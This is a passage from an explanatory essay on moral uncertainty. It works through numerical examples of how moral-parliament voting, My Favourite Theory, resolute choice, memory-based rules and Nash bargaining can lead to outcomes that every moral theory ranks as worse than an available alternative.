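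Separate votes cause the loss in Jason's original example, while trades between pairs of theories cause it in this one. In both cases, the delegates making each decision ignore how much it harms the theory left out. A deal among all the delegates could avoid both losses if they kept to it.

Even giving each theory its own share of the resources, without voting, can lead to a dominated result. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, a view that opposes creating new people. Each theory controls half her money. Giving all the money to a fertility charity would be worth +10 on utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism. Giving it all to a contraception charity would be worth −10 on utilitarianism and +10 on anti-natalism, and giving it all to a malaria charity would be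 worth +3 on both.

If each theory funds its favourite charity, the donations cancel out and the total is 0 on both theories. Neither theory gains by being the only one to move its half to the malaria charity. If the utilitarian half went there while the anti-natalist half still went to contraception, the total would be −3.5 on utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does what is best given the other's choice, but together they do worse than they could.

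Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that someone who faces several choices should give priority in each one to the theory on which that choice matters more than the others she expects to face. This requires comparing choices only within each theory. It would solve Jason's problem, since virtue theory would decide about the dismissals, non-consequentialism about the messages and consequentialism about the donation, and all three motions would fail. But he would have to know about the other two motions before deciding on the first.

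### My Favourite Theory and expected news

Jason could also avoid the loss by following My Favourite Theory. If virtue theory were his favourite, he would reject dismissal by email and accept the other two changes. No other package is better on virtue theory, so this one can't be dominated. The argument works as long as his favourite theory stays the same. Gustafsson's 2022 result concerns cases where it changes.

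An agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories. She knows that a newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which and considers each equally likely. Reading the paper will raise her credence in the favoured theory to 1/2 + ε and lower her credence in the other to 1/2 − ε, where ε is more than 0 and less than 1/4. She then has two options, "up" and "down", whose values depend on the paper's contents.

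| News | Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Favours Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Favours Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Favours Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Going up is always better on the theory that the news has favoured, so My Favourite Theory tells her to go up whatever she learns. To see how good this plan is on Theory 1, she has to ask how likely the news is to favour Theory 1 if that theory is correct:

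P(news favours T1 | T1) = P(T1 | news favours T1) × P(news favours T1) / P(T1) = (1/2 + ε) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 + ε

The expected value of always going up, given Theory 1, is therefore:

(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

Always going up has an expected value of 3 + 4ε, which is less than the 4 from always going down because ε is less than 1/4. The calculation for Theory 2 is the same, so always going up is worse than always going down on both theories. If ε is 0.1, the agent will be 60% confident in the favoured theory, and always going up has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory.

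This problem is similar to Jason's. Compared with going down, a theory gains 1 when it wins and loses 3 when it loses, so it must win more than three quarters of the time to gain overall. Here the correct theory wins only 60% of the time. In the three-motion example, each theory won two votes out of three, which wasn't enough either.

Unlike the recruiter's scheme, this plan doesn't guarantee a loss. If Theory 1 is correct and the news favours it, going up turns out better than going down would have been. The plan is worse in expectation, so the result applies to theories that can assign expected values to risky plans and doesn't apply to theories that merely rank outcomes. If both theories assign expected values, the agent's uncertainty about which is correct doesn't justify choosing the plan, because she knows it has a lower expected value on either.

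### The other rules make the same choice

Gustafsson shows that several rival rules recommend the same dominated plan. The table lists what each rule recommends after either piece of news, with ε set to 0.1. The last three rules score options narrowly.

| Rule | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option (chance of being right) | 60% | 40% |
| Borda rule | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lockhart's equal best and worst scores | 0.6 | 0.4 |
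| Variance voting | +0.2 | −0.2 |

With only two options, these rules all follow the theory with more credence. They take no account of how much the other theory has at stake, which loses three times as much by going up in this situation as it would gain by going up in the other situation. A moral parliament that voted after the news would do the same, by 60 delegates to 40.

Broad scoring might help, but Gustafsson doubts that it can work. According to total utilitarianism, any amount of happiness could be greater, so no possible option is best and Lockhart's rule has no top score to use. Variance has a similar problem when values have no limit. MacAskill and colleagues propose a measure over all possible options, based on the agent's fundamental prior credences. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on her past credences. If the measure worked, broad variance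 voting would avoid the dominated plan, because it would use the same exchange rate between the theories in every decision.

Gustafsson also gives a more general argument. Without an exchange rate, the agent can say only that she has two options after the news, that the theories disagree about them and that one theory is more credible. She then seems to have no reason to do anything except follow the more credible theory. If her choice depends only on the options still open to her, she must go up in both situations. She could avoid this by committing to a plan before reading the paper, but Gustafsson objects that she would then be ignoring new moral evidence.

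### Stakes that don't depend on the news

Gustafsson also gives a version in which the agent's options don't depend on which theory a philosophy paper supports, since that dependence may seem strange. After the agent reads the paper, a random event, such as a fair coin toss, determines the value of going up. If the coin lands heads, going up is worth 7 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, and if it lands tails, these values are reversed. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories.

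My Favourite Theory and the other four rules tell her to go up when the coin suits the favoured theory and down when it doesn't. Suppose Theory 1 is correct. If the news favours it, she gets 7 or 6 with equal chances, for an average of 6.5. If the news favours Theory 2, she gets 6 or 1, for an average of 3.5. The expected value of the plan is:

(1/2 + ε) × 6.5 + (1/2 − ε) × 3.5 = 5 + 3ε

The result is the same for Theory 2. Always going down is worth 6, so it dominates the plan whenever ε is less than 1/3. When ε is 0.1, the plan is worth 5.3. For this to happen, the agent only needs to expect that her credences will shift and that chance will decide which theory has more to lose.

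### Which probabilities to use

Someone might ask why the agent should use 60% to evaluate the plan on Theory 1 when, before reading the paper, she thinks the news is equally likely to favour either theory.

The 60% comes from conditionalising on Theory 1, which means setting aside every possibility in which Theory 1 is false. The news favours Theory 1 in most of the remaining possibilities. This makes sense because, if moral arguments are at all informative, a strong new argument is more likely to support the correct theory.

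The alternative is imaging, in which the agent moves her credence in each possibility where Theory 1 is false to the most similar possibility where it is true, instead of setting the former aside. Imaging leaves the content of the paper unchanged, so the news still has a one-half chance of favouring Theory 1.

But imaging doesn't solve the problem for My Favourite Theory. In the first case, always going up is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on either theory with imaging, which is even further below 4. In the version with the coin, the plan's value falls to 5, while the alternative's stays at 6.

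Gustafsson rejects imaging because it would also count against maximising expected choiceworthiness in cases where that rule seems right. Suppose the two theories share a scale and the news will raise the agent's credence in one of them to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6. Whatever the news, going up has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and going down has 3, so an agent who follows the rule always goes up. Under imaging, always going up is worth 3 on each theory and always going down is worth 4, so her plan appears to be dominated. With conditional probabilities, the values are 4 and 3, so her plan is not dominated. My Favourite Theory fails with either method, but whether maximising expected choiceworthiness also fails depends on which one is used.

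### Why Gustafsson changed his mind

In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman claimed that My Favourite Theory had an advantage over My Favourite Option. The result removes much of that advantage, because both rules can require a plan that is worse according to every theory.

The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent's favourite theory assigns 5 to going up and 4 to going down, while another theory assigns them 1 and 4. More seems to be at stake on the second theory, but Gustafsson replied that this comparison requires an exchange rate between the two theories' units. Gustafsson still accepts this reply, but it doesn't apply to the newer argument, which compares a theory's small gain in one situation with the same theory's larger loss in another.

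This gives no reason to switch to the Borda rule or variance voting, since their narrow versions fail in the same way. Gustafsson instead concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach, even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, provided they stay fixed. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory.

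## Planning ahead, keeping commitments and remembering past votes

Jason's three motions made every theory worse off because his delegates voted on each motion separately. An obvious fix is to have them vote once, on a plan for all future decisions. This would remove dominated sequences, and Newberry and Ord point out that it would also prevent the objection that the timing of the votes is arbitrary.

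### One vote on everything

Three motions give eight packages, which the table groups by how many motions pass. The three theories again have equal credence. Within each group, which theory gets which value depends on which motions pass, since each motion harms a different theory.

| What passes | Values on the three theories | Packages that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| No motion | 0, 0, 0 | Any single motion |
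| One motion | −3, +1, +1 | Either pair that includes it |
| Two motions | −2, −2, +2 | No motion; the third motion alone; all three |
| All three motions | −1, −1, −1 | No motion; any single motion |

Every package loses to some other package, so voting on whole plans exposes the cycle that separate votes had hidden.

Suppose no theory's view of one motion depends on what happens to the others. Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, and Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017), in *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, both point out that the only package that could then beat all the rest is the one that takes the majority position on each motion. If there is another package that every theory ranks higher, no package beats all the others.

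Gehrlein and colleagues also calculate that, with two motions and many voters whose rankings are otherwise random, a winning package exists 83.3% of the time, barely more than the 82.5% for four unrelated options. However, voting on two motions can't make every theory worse off, because any two majorities share at least one delegate, who gets her way on both motions. With three motions, there may be no delegate who belongs to every majority.

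The cycle does less harm here than it did with the recruiter. If Jason makes one binding choice, there is no later vote for anyone to exploit, and he needs only a rule that never picks a package when every theory prefers another. The Borda rule picks the package with no changes, which scores 1. Tarsney's uncovered set excludes only the package of all three motions. If each delegate votes for her favourite package, the 40 consequentialists win under Jason's original credences, so the first two motions pass and the third fails. That package isn't dominated, but this way of voting amounts to applying My Favourite Theory to a whole life.

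The vote has to cover all the packages at once. If Jason instead compared them in pairs, starting with no changes and adding one motion at a time, each addition would win and he would end up with all three motions.

The bundle also has to cover all the motions. Larger bundles tend to reduce the danger, but not always. Suppose Jason bundles the dismissals with the secret reading and leaves the donation for later. Under the Borda rule, passing both motions in the bundle scores 0.33, passing either one alone scores 0 and passing neither scores −0.33, so both pass. The refusal of the donation then passes by two to one, and Jason ends up with the dominated package again.

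Covering every motion in a single decision soon becomes impossible, because the number of packages doubles with each motion. Thirty motions give more than a billion. If the motions don't affect one another, a delegate can describe her view with thirty numbers, but most real decisions do affect later ones. Chance adds further complications. If a relevant coin toss precedes each of only three motions, Jason may face any of 14 situations, and there are 16,384 possible plans for responding to them. This is why Newberry and Ord call the single decision "intractably complex".

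### Keeping to a plan

Even a parliament that could choose a plan for everything would still have to carry it out. Suppose Jason's delegates adopt the plan to make no changes. When the question of dismissals comes up on Monday, two thirds of them will want to depart from that plan.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents should sometimes practise resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even where they would otherwise have chosen differently. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he notes that an agent who reasons backward from her later choices will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a modest fee for something she could have done better herself for free. Jason's recruiter charges such a fee when she takes £50 to leave him alone. A resolute Jason could plan to refuse all her offers, keep to the plan and hire A for free.

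Resolute choice also helps in Gustafsson's case where a forthcoming paper will raise the agent's credence in one of two theories from 50% to 60%. She can compare four plans before reading the paper.

| Plan | Expected value on Theory 1 | Expected value on Theory 2 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up only if the news favours Theory 1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Up only if the news favours Theory 2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
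| Always down | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Always up | 3.4 | 3.4 | −1 |

The Borda rule now selects the plan of always going down. My Favourite Theory permits either of the first two plans, because each is best according to one of the tied theories. Neither rule permits always going up, though both required it when the agent waited for the news.

The first of Gustafsson's two objections is that a resolute agent ignores new moral evidence, since she goes down even after the paper has made Theory 1 more credible.

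A defender can reply that the agent took the evidence into account beforehand. She knew that a paper was coming and how much it would change her credence, and she judged the change too small to justify a different plan, given what each theory stood to lose. If the paper were going to raise her credence to 80%, always going up would be worth 4.2 on each theory, and the Borda rule would choose that plan. So a plan can respond to evidence that the agent foresees, but the objection still holds for arguments that nobody had thought of when she made the plan.

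Gustafsson's second objection is that resolute choice privileges one moment. The agent goes down if she makes her plan the day before she reads the paper, but up if she makes it the day after. The two theories and the values of her options are the same on both days, and Gustafsson sees no reason why the earlier day should have more authority. The best answer may be that only the earlier plan covers both possible pieces of news. It can give a theory a larger gain in one case in return for a loss in the other. After the news only one case is left, so this trade is no longer possible.

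That answer conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that options she can no longer reach don't matter. When the recruiter makes her last offer, Jason has to choose between A and C, and it is hard to see why an opportunity that has already gone should affect which of them he hires. But Gustafsson argued that without exchange rates, following the principle can lead to a dominated plan. He concedes that the principle may look less plausible to someone who rejects consequentialism, so he stipulates that both theories in his examples are consequentialist. Most moral parliaments include theories on which the past matters in its own right, and the delegates for those theories needn't accept the principle in general.

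Jason's delegates would still need a reason to keep to a plan. The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that an agent has a reason if she does better by following the plan than she would have done by never adopting it. All of Jason's delegates can accept this at the start, because without the plan they would pay the £50. Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies when the last offer arrives. By then Jason no longer faces the recruiter's fee, and his alternative to A is C, which 70 delegates prefer.

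### An agent that can bind itself

The designer of a decision procedure might remove the later choice. For example, a program could adopt a plan and then disable its ability to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that this can prevent exploitation, but he points out that it changes the problem. The ability to bind oneself is an extra option at the start, and using it may require giving something up.

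Suppose binding himself costs Jason £20. His delegates would prefer that to paying the recruiter £50, but he would still end up with less than if he had refused every offer without binding himself. If binding cost £60, they would pay the recruiter instead. Gustafsson thinks this is enough to show that binding doesn't vindicate cyclic preferences. A designer who can arrange binding cheaply has less reason to worry about this.

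If binding is free, the delegates must decide what to bind themselves to. They could commit to hiring A, B or C, but majority voting over those commitments reproduces the original cycle. Any of the three commitments would still avoid a dominated result. However, binding also prevents the agent from correcting a bad plan, because the mechanism that stops a recruiter would also stop anyone who had found a mistake.

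An ordinary promise can sometimes have the same effect. Suppose Jason tells A that she has the job before the recruiter calls, and non-consequentialism holds that breaking this promise would be worse than hiring the less qualified applicant. At the last offer, the 30 non-consequentialist delegates then join the 30 virtue delegates in voting against the swap to C, which fails by 60 to 40. Refusing B therefore leads to A, which 70 delegates prefer to B, so the second offer fails too. Since refusing to pay then means keeping A for free, the delegates unanimously refuse.

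Gustafsson argues that merely deciding on a plan in private gives a person no reason to stick to it. On many moral theories a promise does give such a reason, but a promise can protect a plan only if the plan involves someone to whom the agent can make it.

### Following the theory violated least recently

Gustafsson and Torpman needed a different kind of consistency for My Favourite Theory, because an agent may have several favourite theories with equal credence. If she could follow any of them each time she chose, a recruiter could money-pump her. In 2014, they proposed that the agent must follow whichever of the tied theories she has violated least recently.

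Suppose Jason finds his three theories equally credible and hasn't yet violated any of them. At each offer, the rule requires him to follow a theory he hasn't violated, and following it leaves it unviolated. So however many offers he receives, at least one theory will have been respected by all his choices. On that theory no swap has made things worse, so if its ranking is transitive, the final result must be at least as good as A. The result therefore can't be A−, which every theory ranks below A. If Jason had already violated all three theories, the same argument would apply to the theory he had gone longest without violating.

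For example, he might follow non-consequentialism at the first offer and swap A for C. He would then swap C for B but refuse to pay £50 to go back to A.

If Jason knows about later offers, he needs a careful definition of what violates a theory. In the scheme where the recruiter first asks for £50 to leave him alone, he might expect that after refusing he would follow non-consequentialism and hire B. Virtue theory would then favour paying, so he could pay and claim to be following it. He can prevent this by counting a choice as a violation of a theory whenever it gives up the best result he could still reach by following that theory to the end. Virtue theory's best reachable result is A for free, so paying violates it. Paying also violates the other two theories, because it rules out B and C. With this definition, the proof covers schemes he foresees, because the surviving theory's best result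 stays within reach at every step.

The rule only has an effect when theories are tied, and Jason's original credences of 30%, 30% and 40% are not tied. He could adapt it by letting only the delegates of the least recently overruled theories vote. At the first of the three swaps, the parliament would replace A with C by 70 to 30, and the virtue delegates would lose their votes. At the second, the 40 consequentialists would outvote the 30 non-consequentialists and keep C. The proof still works, because the winning side always includes a theory that the parliament hasn't overruled.

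This approach gives up majority rule, because after two disagreements consequentialism decides everything, even when 60 of the 100 delegates oppose it. The theory left in control need not be the most credible one. If the credences were 49%, 26% and 25%, the two smaller theories could outvote the largest once, and the theory with 26% could then outvote the one with 25%. From then on, the theory with 26% would decide everything. Which theory ended up in control would depend on the order in which the disagreements arose.

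A fairer rule would give the losing theories a turn, but it would expose Jason to the money pump again. Suppose the theories are equally credible and Jason always follows one that he has just violated. He swaps A for C as consequentialism recommends, which violates virtue theory. He then follows virtue theory and swaps C for B, which violates consequentialism. So he follows consequentialism again and pays £50 to swap B for A. Each theory favours at least one of these swaps, but Jason ends up with A and £50 less, which all of them rank below what he had at the start.

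Memory doesn't help in the forthcoming paper's case either. Gustafsson notes that there are no ties after the news, so the version of My Favourite Theory with the extra rule recommends the same dominated plan as the simple version.

### Wise choice

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends a policy he calls wise choice, which uses memory without giving any theory permanent control. A wise agent predicts her later choices and reasons backward from them, but she allows that what is rational later may depend on what she has already done or on a plan she has adopted. Unlike a resolute agent, she doesn't act as if one choice at the start could settle the whole series.

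In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use this idea to protect another method that produces cycles. They consider people who can't tell whether an action will do more good than harm in the far future. They propose that these people set aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better, and choose what is best for the rest. Different comparisons set aside different beneficiaries, so the method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

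They prevent the pump in two stages, using a more cautious ranking that underlies their method. This ranking places one option above another only if the first is at least as good on every reasonable set of probabilities and better on some. It leaves many pairs undecided but never cycles. The agent first discards any plan that would at some point have her choose an option the cautious ranking places below what another workable plan would give her from there. She then applies their method, which can cycle, only to the remaining plans.

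Suppose an agent can take A now, or wait and choose between B and a slightly worse version of A. Under the cautious ranking, B is not comparable with either version of A. If she waits, she is allowed to take B but not the worse version of A, because she has already passed up the better one. She has to remember that earlier choice, since nothing about the remaining options alone rules out the worse version of A.

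A moral parliament has its own cautious ranking, which places one result above another only when every theory does. Jason could use it to discard dominated plans, then let his delegates vote on the rest. In the recruiter's scheme, this rules out paying the £50 and leaves A, B and C. The majorities over those three still cycle, so he needs a rule such as Borda to pick one, but he can't end up with A−. Under the same procedure, Jason takes the applicant offered for free by whichever of Cantwell's three agencies he uses.

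Kollin and colleagues describe wise choice as a minor violation of separability and stress that it never goes against the cautious ranking. But it can go against the ranking the agent set out to follow. They admit that in their version of the recruiter's scheme, the agent ends up with B although their method ranks A− above it. If Jason's parliament settled on B, it would likewise have to overrule the 70 delegates who would rather pay. They also suspect that their rule goes wrong when the agent could gather information that would change which beneficiaries she sets aside.

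A record of past choices isn't always enough to avoid a dominated plan. In the forthcoming paper's case, the agent chooses only once, so she has no earlier choices to consult. She must instead remember what she had planned to do if the news had gone the other way.

When Jason doesn't know which decisions are coming, a record of past choices can also make their order matter. Suppose he passes the motions on dismissals and on secret reading before he hears about the donation. Refusing the donation would then leave every theory worse off than if he had made no changes, so he must accept it. Consequentialism ends at +2 and the other two theories at −2. If the donation had come first, one of the other theories would have won.

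Sometimes even a perfect memory of past decisions can't prevent an outcome that is worse on every theory than another the agent could have reached. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and chooses among three projects worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number is the value on one theory and the second the value on the other. She picks the third as a compromise. An unexpected decision then comes up, in which saying yes is worth (−5, +5) and saying no is worth nothing. If she says no, she ends with (4, 4), but the first project and a yes would have given her (5, 5). If she says yes, she ends with (−1, 9), but the second project and a no would have given her (0, 10). She can avoid this only by reopening the first decision.

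### When a parliament may reopen a decision

Newberry and Ord leave open the question of "when to repeal policies" that a parliament has already chosen. The recruiter's swaps work again if any majority can reopen any question, but if nobody can, the agent in the last example is stuck with a result that both her theories reject.

The safest rule is to reopen a decision only when every theory prefers the new plan. This lets the agent exchange her compromise for the first project and a yes. No series of such changes can form a pump, because each one is an improvement according to every theory. But a theory with a single delegate could block any change, which greatly favors whatever the parliament decided first. New moral evidence also could never reopen a decision under this rule, because an argument that raised the agent's credence in a theory from 50% to 95% would give that theory more delegates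 without changing how any theory ranks the plans.

She could instead reopen a decision whenever her credences change by enough, but any fixed threshold short of certainty will be too low for some decisions. Suppose that, as in the case of the forthcoming paper, the news will favour one of two equally credible theories, and acting on it would gain 1 on the favoured theory and lose *k* on the other. A policy of acting on the news is then worthwhile on both theories only if the news raises her credence in the favoured theory above *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 75% if *k* is 3 and 99% if *k* is 99.

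A more promising test is whether the plan already allowed for what has happened. If the agent expected the paper and chose her plan with both possible results in mind, she has no reason to vote again when it arrives. She does have a reason if she comes across an argument or option she hadn't considered. So Jason could reopen his choice when a fourth applicant appears, but not when the recruiter offers him someone he has already compared with the others.

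This test depends on what he happened to think of, and a recruiter could send him new applicants just to force another vote. So he would also need to refuse any result that all his theories rank below one he had given up. She could then still move him from A to C and from C to B, but she couldn't sell him A again for £50.

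## Bargaining and lotteries in place of majority votes

Instead of holding majority votes, Jason could also let his delegates bargain until they all accept a deal. Or he could pick a theory at random, with each theory's chance equal to his credence in it, and do what it recommends. Each method protects him from some money pumps but exposes him to others.

### The Nash solution

Bostrom's delegates were supposed to bargain, but he didn't specify how. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, filled this gap with a standard model from economics. It starts from a disagreement point, which specifies how well each theory does if the talks fail. A theory's gain from an option is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory minus the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should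 settle on whatever maximises the product of their gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight the gains by credence, so the agent picks the option x that maximises:

(CW₁(x) − CW₁(d))^c₁ × (CW₂(x) − CW₂(d))^c₂ × …

Here d is the disagreement point, and no theory may end up below it. Lotteries over the options also count as options, so every theory must evaluate risky options.

Maximising the product of gains favours an even division. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because their product is 16 rather than 12.

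Suppose Jason's delegates bargain over the three motions on dismissals, employees' messages and the donation. His theories are equally credible. If the talks fail, each theory gets its worst possible result, −3.

| What passes | Gains over −3 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| No motion | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |
| One motion | 0, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Two motions | 1, 1, 5 | 5 |
| All three motions | 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

The delegates agree to pass nothing. No lottery gives a larger product of gains, because each motion that passes lowers the sum of the three gains, and three numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. A single bargain cannot produce a result that every theory ranks below another available result, because the better result would have a larger product.

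Jason doesn't need an exchange rate for this. If he multiplied virtue theory's scores by a thousand, every product would rise by the same factor and the same package would win. Splitting a theory into ten identical varieties makes no difference either, because their exponents add up to the original credence.

A theory that is indifferent between all outcomes causes more trouble. Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the method gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in such a theory. The theory can't gain from any option, so every option's product of gains is zero. Jason would have to exclude the theory before the bargaining starts.

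### What happens if the talks fail

When people bargain, their situation usually determines what happens if they don't agree. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so someone has to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point, for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory its worst result, letting a theory drawn at random in proportion to credence decide, and doing nothing. Rethink Priorities' guide *Metanormative Methods* also mentions falling back on My Favourite Theory. A parliament might instead fall back on its usual majority votes.

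The table shows what each choice would mean for the three motions if Jason had his original credences of 30% in virtue theory, 30% in non-consequentialism and 40% in consequentialism.

| If the talks fail | Value on the three theories | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst result | −3, −3, −3 | No motion passes |
| Nothing changes | 0, 0, 0 | No motion passes |
| The delegates vote on each motion | −1, −1, −1 | No motion passes |
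| A theory drawn by credence decides | −0.8, −0.8, −0.4 | 96% chance that no motion passes, 4% chance that the first two pass |
| The favourite theory decides | −2, −2, +2 | The first two motions pass |

In the last case, consequentialism's delegates already have the best result they could get, so they have no reason to make a deal. When the fallback is a random draw, they have less to lose if bargaining fails than the delegates of the other two theories, and this stronger position gives them a small chance of getting their preferred option.

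A badly chosen disagreement point can even bring back fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in common-sense morality and 1% in a theory on which she should devote her life to insects. An ordinary life is worth 1 on common-sense morality and 0 on the insect theory, while the insect life is worth 0 on common-sense morality and 1 on the insect theory. If failure to agree is worth 0 on both theories, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 1% chance of the insect life. But if failure is worth −100 on common-sense morality and still 0 on the insect theory, the solution is the insect life for certain, because a bargainer representing common-sense morality would accept almost any agreement to avoid failure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such cases and say it is unclear whether real decisions meet it.

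In the proposal by Kaczmarek and colleagues, each theory spends its own share of the agent's money if bargaining fails. They justify this disagreement point by analogy with a market, where people own things before they trade. Given this disagreement point, the Nash solution for the donor torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism is to give everything to the malaria charity. The approach makes sense for a budget, but not for a decision about whom to hire, where there is nothing to divide among the theories.

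### When the menu changes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who has to choose between grant applications. Suppose he is evenly split between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
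| Migraine research using vast numbers of rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result among the applications. Without the rat research, the disagreement point is 10 and 0, and the disease programme wins with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the rat research, which Abdullah would never fund, lowers the disagreement point to −50 and 0. This changes his decision to the cash transfers, because their gains of 60 and 10 have a larger product than the disease programme's gains of 65 and 9.

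Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point. This solves the problem with the rat research but doesn't guarantee contraction consistency. If the leaflets are removed instead, the worst remaining results are 10 and 9, so the disease programme no longer offers the humans-only theory any gain. Abdullah would now toss a coin between the disease programme and the cash transfers, even though he hadn't chosen the leaflets when they were available.

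The Nash solution satisfies contraction consistency if the disagreement point stays fixed, because removing some options then doesn't change the products of the others. This also prevents cycles among definite options, since each has a fixed score. Suppose Jason rules out lotteries and treats hiring nobody as the disagreement point. Each theory values its first choice 3 units above hiring nobody, its second choice 2 and its last choice 1. The weighted products are 1.91 for applicant C, 1.83 for A and 1.71 for B. Jason would hire C over B even though 60 of his 100 delegates prefer B to C, as he might under broad scoring.

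Once lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution breaks another consistency condition, the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent who ranks L at least as high as M must also rank a lottery between L and any third option N at least as high as the same lottery with M in place of L. So if she ranks A and B equally, she can't prefer a lottery between them to A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the violation with an example in which James can give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. Suppose he has equal credence in two theories. On one, the poverty donation is worth 1 and the animal donation 0. On the other, these values are reversed. The disagreement point is worth 0 on both. Each donation yields no gain on one of the theories, so its product of gains is zero. A coin toss between the donations has an expected gain of 0.5 on each theory,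 so its product is positive. The Nash solution therefore ranks the toss strictly above both of its possible results.

It is also indifferent between tossing the coin and splitting the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. They don't regard violating independence as an objection in itself, because any method that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory.

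However, the violation can cost James money. Suppose he tosses the coin and it picks poverty. Someone offers him another toss for a fee that both theories count as a loss of 0.01. Keeping the result gives the animal theory nothing, while a new toss gives each theory an expected gain of 0.49, so he pays. The same reasoning applies after the next toss. Yet on every theory, a single free toss has a higher expected value than any plan that includes paid tosses. To avoid paying for more tosses, James has to stick to the first result, much as a resolute agent sticks to a plan.

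### One bargain or many

Jason's delegates rejected all three motions because they bargained over them together. If they take up each motion separately, they have only two options, pass and reject, and any gain for one theory is a loss for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories have opposite preferences over two options, the Nash solution is a lottery weighted by credence, as long as the disagreement point gives each theory its worse result. Two of Jason's three equally credible theories support each motion, so each motion passes with a probability of two thirds.

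The expected result is −2/3 on every theory, compared with 0 for rejecting all three motions. All three motions pass with probability 8/27, so bargaining in small steps can produce the dominated plan that a single bargain had ruled out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Killing matters much more under common-sense morality, and the donation matters much more under utilitarianism. If she bargains over both choices at once, she lets the two die and funds extinction-risk work, which is worth 9 under each theory. If she bargains over them separately, she tosses a coin for each, so she has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving the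 money to homeless people, which is worth −9 under each theory.

The grouping can also determine which theory loses most. Suppose Jason's delegates bargain over the dismissals and the messages together and leave the donation for later, with the worst results in each bargain as its disagreement point. The first two motions each pass with a probability of one half, and the refusal of the donation passes with a probability of two thirds. Consequentialism then has an expected value of −1, and the other theories have −1/3 each. If a different motion came last, the theory that opposed it would have the −1, so the result again depends on the order in which Jason hears about the motions.

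Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should bargain over all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should. This gives a principled reason for choosing one scale over another, but it doesn't help Jason with a motion he hasn't heard of yet.

Even when the agent knows what is coming, she has to decide whether to bargain before or after she learns more. In the example of the forthcoming philosophy paper, delegates who bargain beforehand agree always to go down, which is worth 4 on each theory. If they wait until the paper has raised credence in the favoured theory to 60%, they go up with 60% probability. Before the paper appears, the expected value of that policy is only 3.64 on each theory.

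Myerson (1981) studied this kind of dependence in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He proved that a rule must be either utilitarian (maximising a sum of the bargainers' scores) or egalitarian (giving them equal gains) if it never picks a dominated result, satisfies contraction consistency and meets a condition on bargaining before or after an uncertainty is resolved. The Nash solution is neither, so it must fail the timing condition even with a fixed disagreement point. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* derives the same two kinds of rule from a requirement about negotiating in stages.

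Adding up scores or equalising gains requires a common unit across theories, which bargaining was meant to avoid. A fixed disagreement point can introduce one unintentionally. If that point lies far below everything on the agenda, the Nash product ranks small changes almost exactly as a weighted sum would. This sum in effect divides each theory's scores by that theory's distance from the disagreement point, so the distances determine how much a gain for one theory counts against a loss for another.

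### Letting a lottery decide

Instead of bargaining, Jason could pick a theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to his credences. Each theory would then have some influence, however small, but Jason would sometimes do what nearly all his delegates oppose. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10% credence in a theory that tells him to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. A lottery gives him a 10% chance of having to push. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

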